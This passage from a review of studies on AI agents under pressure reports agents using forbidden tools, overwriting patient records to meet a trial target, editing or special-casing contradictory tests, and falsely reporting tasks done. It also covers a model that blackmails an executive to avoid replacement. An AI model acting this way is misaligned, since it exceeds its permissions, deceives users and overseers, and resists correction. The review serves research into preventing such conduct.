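The researchers also tried shielding the part of the agent that makes plans from error messages and urgent requests. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini's adherence from 0.468 to 0.558 but GPT-4o's only from 0.545 to 0.561. Shielding removed about 44% of the gap in adherence between low and high pressure for Gemini and 12% for GPT-4o. The researchers say this confirms that agents break rules because they perceive pressure, not because the task is complex. The Gemini result gives that explanation some support. For GPT-4o, either shielding failed to block most of the pressure or something else caused most of the drop in adherence.

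The design cannot isolate that cause, because high pressure combined urgency, scarce resources and, in some tasks, the absence of any permitted solution. In the Tokyo case, when the researchers removed the urgent wording but left the trains too slow, the agent refused to break the rule. That is good evidence about urgency in one scenario, but the same comparison across all the tasks would have been much more informative than the averages.

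### More pressure on the same task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) kept the task fixed while raising the pressure in steps. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a safe tool and a dangerous one, such as one that reads a log by giving the agent more access than it should have. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always fails, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, so changing the request would not help.

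The agent then receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure. Each run uses one kind of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own future, offers of power, or weaker oversight. In the time version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also become more senior, from automated systems up to executives and board members.

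Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios before any of these messages and 46.9% by the end. Use rose under all six kinds of pressure, so the cause is not specific to a shortage of time or resources. Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the increase either, because when the researchers asked the models directly, they answered in more than 99% of cases that the tool was off limits. BAITBENCH's agents, similarly, often recognized that their exploits were invalid.

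However, the first figure covers one round of up to twelve turns, and the second covers as many as 13 rounds. If an agent has a constant chance *q* of using the tool in each round, its chance of using it at some point in 13 rounds is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹³.

If *q* differs between scenarios, the overall rate will be lower than this formula gives for the average *q*. The formula is therefore an upper limit on what repetition alone could produce:

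| Model | First round | Upper limit from repetition | Observed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.5% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 38.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 12.2% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds its limit. Something must have made it more likely to use the tool in later rounds, whether the messages or the growing number of failures. Pressure may well have affected the other models too, but their totals do not establish it. Sehwag and colleagues report that when some models, including GPT-4o, used the tool, they did so immediately after a pressure message more than 90% of the time. But every new round began with such a message, so an agent that acted early in a round would show the same pattern. Twelve neutral reminders to continue would have been a useful control.

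The name of the tool sometimes mattered more than the pressure. The rate at which o4-mini used the dangerous tool rose from 7.8% to 15.8% over the full series of pressure messages. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about it, the final rate was 59.3%.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) changed only the wording of the request. In one of their 40 scenarios, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 patients have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10. One model labeled these values likely data-entry errors and overwrote all 25 records.

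In each scenario, one version of the request orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only mentions how much depends on it. Averaged over 12 models, agents committed deliberate violations in about 34% of runs with the order and 29% without it. Eight models committed them more often with the order and three less often, while Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. Each model had about 40 runs per wording, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Both wordings apply pressure, so the experiment does not measure the effect of having a target at all.

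*BazaarBench* (2026) adds deadlines and sales targets to a simulated second-hand market. Agents' attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, but agents also made 32% more deals, so the rate rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6 per hundred deals. Sellers failed in one of three ways in 19% of completed sales to tested buyers, up from 14%. Because the deadlines and targets were added together, the increases could be due to time pressure, optimization pressure or both.

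### Impossible tasks and a way to stop

Agents also break rules when they are under no time pressure. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description. A test might require a function to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by disobeying them.

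GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on real software projects when one test expected the wrong result, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of small self-contained problems with one wrong expected result. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for them. One agent created a value that counted as equal to any text.

Repeated failure seems to have contributed a little to the cheating. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory project tasks from 33% to 38%. But agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, the opposite of what we would expect if they cheated because of a long struggle. This evidence is not decisive, because a working cheat may also be harder to find on a hard task.

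In the main experiment, the agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns, even if they had already explained that a test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues then let them end a run by asking for human help. On the contradictory project tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These results are the clearest evidence that an option to report failure can reduce violations, although performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly.

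The option helps partly because it ends the run before the agent can try anything else. Sehwag and colleagues instead continued the run when an agent gave up, and sent it the next, more forceful message. GPT-4o gave up in about half of the rounds, so in some scenarios it may have used the forbidden tool only after trying to stop. The rate of forbidden tool use in such an experiment is relevant to workplaces where managers refuse to accept that a task cannot be done, but it overstates the risk where managers do accept it.

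Agents sometimes fake a result even when they could admit failure. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 477 tasks that put an agent under pressure with a version that did not, and the agent could always report a problem honestly. In one task, agents had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's original name, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

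The test covered nine models, including some current ones. The judge found no deception by Claude Opus 5, little by GPT-6 Astra, and the highest rate in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one case, Gemini reached a limit on email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. So pressure does not make every agent lie, but measuring how much it adds for the agents that do requires comparing the paired versions. Zhang and colleagues say that attributing differences between those versions to pressure is itself a challenge.

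The label task also suggests why an agent might not report that a task is impossible. Suppose the agent's training reward is 1 for passing a check, 0 for failing it and *u* for reporting that the task is impossible. If a fake would pass with probability *q*, reporting has a higher expected reward only when *u* is greater than *q*. If the reward for reporting is 0, even a fake that rarely passes has a higher expected reward than reporting.

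Rewarding every report that a task is impossible, however, can lead agents to give up on tasks they might have solved. At *u* = 0.5, an agent that can't fake a solution and has a 40% chance of solving a task honestly would do better to call it impossible. Designers can avoid this by rewarding such reports only on tasks they know are impossible. They could create these tasks by altering tests, as Zhong and colleagues did, and mix them with ordinary ones.

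### A pattern called "desperate"

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) investigates what happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between its first honest attempt at a task and a fake, which rates of cheating do not show. The researchers had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back to the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons. For each emotion, they extracted a vector, a list of numbers that describes the pattern of activity typical of stories about that emotion.

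In other text, each vector was most active in passages about its own emotion. The researchers also varied the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, changing nothing else. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The researchers next gave the model programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a faster calculation. (If the numbers in every list were evenly spaced, for example, it could work out the sum from the first number, the last number and the length.) It wrote code that relied on this property and would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector was weak during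 the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed.

A pattern can rise before cheating without causing it, so the researchers also changed the model's activity directly by adding vectors to it while the model worked. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Weakening "calm" also increased reward hacking, and the model's text then included outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion. Someone who judged the model's state only from its reasoning, as Jiang and Tang did, could miss the "desperate" pattern in these cases.

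The same vectors also affected blackmail. An early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive responsible. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the opposite. Anthropic notes that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

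These experiments show that the "desperate" pattern can influence cheating. They are weaker evidence about how much ordinary cheating it causes, because an artificial boost may be stronger than anything that occurs naturally. A more direct test would be to hold the pattern at its first-attempt level as the model keeps failing, and see how often it still cheats. The pattern's name may also be imprecise. The vector was taken from stories about desperate people, which tend to involve urgency, high stakes or a lack of options, so it may partly represent those.

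Anthropic itself stresses that the experiments do not show that the model feels desperate. The "desperate" vector was also active when the model read an executive's pleading emails. Such vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, even if it belongs to a character in a story, and do not track a lasting mood. Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* challenges even this term by comparing what the patterns do with what emotions do in living things.

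### Reactions learned from human writing

Anthropic suggests that models learn these reactions from people. A model that learns to predict human writing has to predict what a character will do when her third attempt has failed and time is running out. It can predict this better if it represents her desperation and connects it with what desperate people do, such as beg, gamble or cheat. Further training teaches the model to play an assistant. Developers describe how the assistant should behave, but they can't cover every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

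The researchers found that the vectors come mostly from the first stage, while later training changes how strongly they respond. In one long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model noticed how quickly it was using its token budget. The hypothesis could therefore help explain context anxiety, in which a model hurries because of a limit it has not reached. Gambling with a nearly empty budget can follow from the payoffs alone, so the hypothesis is not needed to explain it.

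Reinforcement learning could also explain why a model cheats after repeated failure. If special cases earned rewards in training when honest attempts had failed, the model would learn to try one after several failures. The "desperate" vector might then be part of how it recognizes that situation. Both explanations could be true, since the model may have learned the pattern from human writing and rewards may then have connected it to special cases.

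To tell these explanations apart, researchers could strengthen the vector in a version of the model that has not had reinforcement learning. If that version also cheats more, the connection probably comes from human writing. Anthropic proposes training models on more text in which people stay composed under pressure. If the connection does come from human writing, this should reduce cheating on impossible tasks even when the rewards stay the same.
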